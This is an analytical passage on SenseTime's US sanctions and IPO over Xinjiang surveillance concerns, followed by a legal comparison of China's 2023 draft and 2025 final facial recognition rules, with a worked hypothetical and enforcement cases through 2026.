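In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put SenseTime and seven other Chinese companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to US technology. The department linked them to repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance in Xinjiang. SenseTime protested in a statement on WeChat, according to Fortune (2019). Co-founder Xu Bing (not Xu Li) was in New York to encourage cooperation with US researchers when he heard the news, the South China Morning Post reported.

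SenseTime replied more fully in the prospectus, saying that the listing named only one subsidiary, Beijing SenseTime, and that the group's past sales in Xinjiang had complied with Chinese law. Those sales made up 0.09% of revenue in 2018 (roughly 1.7 million yuan), 0.6% in 2019 (roughly 18 million yuan) and 0.002% in 2020 (roughly 69,000 yuan). There were none in the first half of 2021.

The figures show that SenseTime did not depend on Xinjiang for its income, but they are weak evidence of what its software did there, since a small contract can still supply a powerful system. They may also be incomplete, because when SenseTime sold through a system integrator, it recorded the integrator as its customer rather than the government agency that would use the software. The prospectus does not specify whether "customers in Xinjiang" includes integrators from other provinces that bought software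 for projects there. SenseTime's compliance with Chinese law does not rebut the US complaint, which was about what the Chinese authorities were doing.

Xu told Bloomberg that the Entity List "has no basis", but admitted that it had hurt SenseTime's plans to expand abroad. However, SenseTime told investors in its prospectus that being on the list had caused no material harm to the business. Both statements could be true, since revenue from outside mainland China rose from 475 million yuan in 2019 to 762 million in 2020 but might have risen faster if SenseTime had not been on the list.

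On 10 December 2021, three days after the prospectus came out, the US Treasury put another subsidiary, SenseTime Group Limited, on a list of "Chinese military-industrial complex companies", whose shares US investors are barred from trading. The Treasury said SenseTime had developed facial recognition that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs, and cited the company's patent applications. The applications are good evidence of what the company wanted to be able to do, but they do not show that anyone used the technology in Xinjiang. SenseTime called the accusations unfounded.

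SenseTime postponed the offering, Lau reported on 13 December in *SenseTime postpones its Hong Kong IPO after Washington blocked U.S. investment* (2021). The company said it remained committed to the sale and would refund small investors in full, according to Yicai Global's *SenseTime to Delay Hong Kong IPO After US Blacklists Chinese AI Giant*.

A week later, SenseTime's *Supplemental Prospectus* gave its US lawyers' view that the ban did not cover shares in the parent company, because the Treasury had named a subsidiary with no publicly traded shares. SenseTime still excluded US investors from the offering because the rules might change. It also said its products were for civilian and commercial use and had no military purpose. That responds to the "military-industrial" label but not to the accusation about ethnicity, because police surveillance is a civilian use.

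The sale went ahead despite the sanctions. The shares opened on 30 December at HK$3.91, above the offer price of HK$3.85, and closed at HK$4.11, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

### What a supplier can refuse to do

SenseTime did not disclaim responsibility for its customers' conduct. In 2021 it adopted three ethics principles, which its prospectus calls sustainability, a human-centric approach and controllable technology. Under the second, the company promises "strong emphasis on human rights, privacy protection and unbiased application of technology". Under the third, it promises human control over AI and compliance with the law wherever it operates.

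A six-member AI Ethics Council oversaw these principles. Its members were four senior managers, one independent director and one outside adviser, a law professor. After an ethics review, the company could reject a proposed product, halt one in development or withdraw one already on sale. The account of the council gives no example of a product SenseTime stopped this way. SenseTime also said it generally required customers to promise not to use its technology for illegal, unethical or inappropriate purposes, and that it regularly checked whether they had permission to collect their data.

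These commitments make it harder to argue that responsibility passes entirely to the customer. A company that can refuse a sale, inspect a customer and end a contract has some control over what happens, and should answer for how it uses that control. Its responsibility has a reasonable limit, because no supplier can review every search a police force runs.

But SenseTime's two assurances conflict. Having less access to a city's data strengthens its privacy argument but makes it less likely to notice a customer misusing the system. Its promise to obey local law does not help much either, since it gives the company no reason to refuse surveillance that the law allows.

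## From the 2023 draft to the rules in force since June 2025

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules on facial recognition on 8 August 2023 and took comments for a month. The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, jointly issued the final text, the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025). It came out on 21 March 2025 and took effect on 1 June.

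### The August 2023 draft

The draft covered companies that sold facial recognition as well as those that used it, according to Conventus Law's *China Facing the Future Chinese Regulators Grapple with Facial Recognition Technology*. Companies using it would have had to prefer passwords, keys or other non-biometric methods wherever these worked equally well.

Article 10 dealt with identifying people from a distance without their noticing. An operator could do this in a public place or business only if it was necessary for national security, public safety or an emergency that threatened someone's life, health or property. An individual or interested party also had to request it. A shop that wanted to recognise returning customers at the door could not have met these conditions.

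Article 11 restricted the use of facial recognition to infer someone's race, ethnicity, religion, health or social class. Hong Kong Free Press' *Firms using facial recognition in China face new rules with some exceptions* (2023) described this as a prohibition, but International Business Times' *China Plans To Restrict Use Of Facial Recognition Tech By Businesses* quotes its wide exceptions for national security, public safety, emergencies and the person's consent.

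Accounts differ on who would have had to file with the local CAC office. Conventus Law mentions only users holding the faces of more than 10,000 people, who would have had 30 working days to file. The South China Morning Post's *China to tighten the rules on use of facial recognition technology* and Yicai Global's *China Publishes Draft Facial Recognition Tech Rules to Protect Privacy* also include anyone using the technology in a public space, however few faces they stored. Conventus Law probably left out this second group.

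Suppliers' systems had to reach at least level three of China's cybersecurity grading scheme, a relatively high standard, and qualified institutions were to test the equipment. Users had to check their equipment every year and adjust its match threshold.

### What the CAC changed

| Subject | 2023 draft | 2025 Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Users and suppliers (Art. 2) | Users, except for research and algorithm training (Art. 2) |
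| Other ways to prove identity | Preferred where they work as well (Art. 4) | Must be available where they work as well (Art. 10) |
| Identifying people at a distance without their noticing | Only for security or emergencies, on request (Art. 10) | No specific rule |
| Inferring ethnicity, religion or health | Only with consent, or for security or emergencies (Art. 11) | No specific rule |
| Welfare claims, property sales and similar matters | Face scans may only assist a manual check (Art. 12) | No specific rule |
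| Hotel rooms, changing rooms and toilets | No cameras or identification devices (Art. 6) | No facial recognition equipment (Art. 13) |
| Where to keep the data | No specific rule | On the device, with exceptions (Art. 8) |
| Filing | Over 10,000 people, or any use in public (Art. 16) | 100,000 people (Art. 15) |
| Yearly equipment checks | Required (Art. 19) | No specific rule |

Most of these changes favour business. Without the yearly checks, the Measures have no rule specifically about accuracy, on which Xu had asked for national standards in 2018. The level-three requirement remains only in a voluntary national standard.

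The final text is stricter in a few places. The draft barred banks, hotels, airports and other named venues from forcing or tricking people into a face scan, and Article 12 of the Measures applies that ban to everyone. The draft required an alternative to face scans at the entrance to managed buildings, and the Measures extend that rule to identity checks in general.

The Measures also define facial recognition, which the draft did not. The definition covers technology that uses facial information to "distinguish an individual's identity". The Measures therefore don't seem to cover a screen that guesses where a shopper comes from without trying to recognise them, like the one in Xu's dumpling example, though PIPL and the court interpretation still apply to it. The CAC also dropped the draft's Article 11, so the Measures have no rule aimed at software that infers ethnicity from a face.

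The CAC said it wanted to avoid excessive restraints and to balance data security against innovation, according to Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued guidelines clarifying regulations on safe application of facial recognition* records that the CAC also referred in its guidance to leaving space for research and development. Some people in China had also complained that some of the draft's clauses were impractical or too broad, according to Global Times' *China mulls first nationwide comprehensive guidelines for use of facial recognition technology*.

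Critics abroad had the opposite complaint. Mendoza (2023), in *China wants to limit facial recognition use, with exceptions*, wrote that the draft restricted private companies but left national security use unrestricted. Zhou (2023), in *Did China Undertake to Limit the Use of Face Recognition*, went further, arguing that the police could avoid every limit by invoking national security. Zhou also predicted that public comments would change the draft only if they made it worse for human rights.

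The removal of Article 11 fits Zhou's prediction. But it probably made little difference to the police, because the draft already made an exception for public safety. Private companies gained more, because the article would have restricted their use of the kind of ethnicity recognition that the US Treasury accused SenseTime of developing. The final text does not exempt the police, so Zhou's claim about them is too sweeping, although other laws can override several of the text's articles.

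### The main duties in the Measures

Article 4 requires "a specific purpose and sufficient necessity", and use of the method that affects people least. Lawyers read "sufficient necessity" differently. Conventus Law took the same phrase in the draft to mean that nothing except facial recognition could achieve the purpose. Baker McKenzie considers it enough that the technology has practical value, such as better security or more convenience.

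Neither reading is convincing. A face scan is nearly always convenient, so on Baker McKenzie's reading almost any system would pass. The Conventus Law reading does not fit Article 10 of the final text, which lets a business offer face scans alongside another method that does the same job. A workable test between these two readings would require the handler to show a real benefit large enough to justify the intrusion.

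Under Article 8, facial information must stay on the device that scans the face, and the operator may not send it over the internet unless a law allows it or each person has given separate consent. A phone that stores its owner's face template in its own memory complies, but an office gate that uploads templates to a cloud server needs one of those exceptions. The rule makes large thefts harder because a thief would have to break into the devices one at a time, but a company can avoid it with a well-designed consent form.

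Article 9 restates PIPL's requirement for an impact assessment and adds detail. The handler must consider whether someone might leak, alter, steal or sell the data, and must repeat the assessment if the purpose or method changes or a major security incident occurs.

Article 13 allows facial recognition equipment in public places only where public security requires it, with clear signs and a reasonably defined scanning area. Taken literally, this would ban a supermarket till that accepts payment by face, even for customers who want to pay that way. The text is unclear on this point, but the CAC probably did not intend such a ban, because Articles 10 and 12 regulate face scans in everyday business and would apply to much less if shops could not use them. Baker McKenzie says that ordinary cameras fall outside the Measures, and that offices closed to the public arguably do not count as public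 places.

Under Article 15, a handler that stores the faces of 100,000 people must file with the provincial CAC office within 30 business days of reaching that number. The handler must explain what it does with the data and how it protects them, and submit its impact assessment. Five photographs of one customer count as one person toward the threshold.

### Companies that train face models

The Measures do not apply to processing faces for research and development or algorithm training in mainland China. A developer with ten million faces in its training set does not have to file, while a gym chain that stores 100,000 members' faces for its turnstiles does. The developer is also exempt from the rule about keeping data on the device, a rule that would make training almost impossible.

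Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation of the Measures, calls this a "loophole" that allows "apparently unrestricted use" of facial recognition for these purposes. Baker McKenzie finds the position unclear but tends to think PIPL's general requirements still apply.

Baker McKenzie has the better argument. The exemption covers only "these Measures", and the CAC cannot use a departmental rule to override a statute. A company that trains face models therefore still needs a legal basis under PIPL, usually separate consent to training, and must meet PIPL's other duties on sensitive data. The exemption's main benefit to the company is that the regulator knows less about its data, since the regulator has no register of the largest training sets.

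The exemption depends on the purpose, so a company would lose it by letting a client search the training set for a live match.

SenseTime benefits from the exemption, because it has itself gathered face data for product development, and from the CAC's decision to drop suppliers from the scope of the rules. Xu does not appear to have commented publicly on the draft or the Measures.

### A shopping centre with 120,000 faces

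A hypothetical shopping centre invites members to register their faces. Cameras at the entrance recognise them and send parking discounts to their phones. The centre has registered 120,000 people and keeps their face templates on a supplier's cloud platform. The centre is the handler because it decides what the system is for.

The centre's first problem is Article 13. Parking discounts are unrelated to public security, so the entrance cameras are hard to defend even if every member has agreed. The centre would be safer with a scanner that members walk up to when they want the discount, which would also avoid scanning other visitors. Baker McKenzie cites a national standard under which looking directly at a device can show separate consent, but walking into a camera's view may not.

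The centre must also tell members who is processing their faces, why, for how long and with what possible effects. It needs their separate consent to the scan and to storage on the supplier's platform, and members under 14 need a parent's consent. It must offer anyone who refuses a reasonable and quick alternative, such as a membership card.

The centre must file within 30 business days, or about six weeks, of registering its 100,000th person. If 400 people join each day, it takes 50 days to grow from 100,000 to 120,000, so it is already late unless public holidays extend the deadline. Under the 2023 draft, it would have had to file much earlier because it used the technology in a public place.

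The supplier is an entrusted party and has the duties PIPL assigns to that role. The Measures add little to these, because they place the duties of notice, assessment and filing on handlers. A supplier that hosted data for 20 separately owned centres with 60,000 faces each could hold 1.2 million faces without anyone having to file.

Suppose a police force uses the same platform to look for 120,000 wanted people. It does not need their consent, and Article 13 permits the cameras if they are necessary for public security and the police mark them clearly. The Measures still apply. The definition of a handler includes any organisation, and Baker McKenzie's example of one-to-many identification is a camera linked to a police database of fugitives. Read literally, the text means the police would have to assess the impact and file, just as the shopping centre would.

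In practice the police have more freedom. Other laws can override the rules on notice and storage, and a separate regulation on public security video systems took effect in April 2025. Article 16 also makes the police joint supervisors of the Measures, so they help enforce rules that apply to them. The supplier's position hardly changes, because if it handles the data on the force's behalf, it is an entrusted party here too.

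### Enforcement up to late 2026

On 15 September 2026 the CAC published ten recent enforcement cases, one of which involved face data. According to the CAC's notice, a property company in Chongqing had installed more than ten cameras on its business premises and stored over 5,000 customers' faces. It used this data to identify customers and match them with estate agents for marketing. The company had not told customers the real purpose, method and use of the data or obtained their separate consent. The local CAC office ordered it to correct its conduct, warned it and fined it an undisclosed amount.

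This closely resembles what property developers were doing before the 2021 rules. The company held far too few faces to reach the new filing threshold, or even the draft's threshold of 10,000. The draft would also have required filing for use in a public place, which might have applied to the company if its premises counted as public.

The CAC cited PIPL and the regulations on network data security in this case but did not mention the Measures. The Measures contain no fines of their own, and Article 18 refers violations to other laws, so a regulator needs PIPL to impose a penalty. The omission therefore doesn't show that the Measures are unimportant, but it makes it hard to tell how much they have added to enforcement.

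Courts have also continued to apply the 2021 interpretation. The Yangtse Evening Post reported that on 29 September 2026 the national database of reference cases added a dispute between a resident named Li and another Chongqing company, a property manager. The manager had put a face scanner at the only entrance to Li's compound. Residents could register their faces in advance, or show an identity card and have the machine compare their face with it. The manager argued that residents had consented, since it had announced the system and nobody had objected. The court rejected this because general approval cannot replace each person's separate consent. It ordered the manager to delete Li's face and identity card data and provide another way in.

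The police have also acted. In July 2026 officers in Gansu, in north-west China, inspected an amusement park whose lockers and entrance gates accepted only face scans. CCTV News's *Ministry of Public Security Publishes Ten Typical Cybersecurity Enforcement Cases* (2026) reports that the park had not informed visitors, had no security measures and lacked a specific purpose and sufficient necessity for collecting face data. Baker McKenzie suggests that convenience is enough to prove necessity. If that were so, the park would have had a good defence on necessity. The police penalised the park and supervised the destruction of the face data it had kept without authority, whereas Guo's lawsuit against the safari park in Hangzhou led to the deletion of only his own data.
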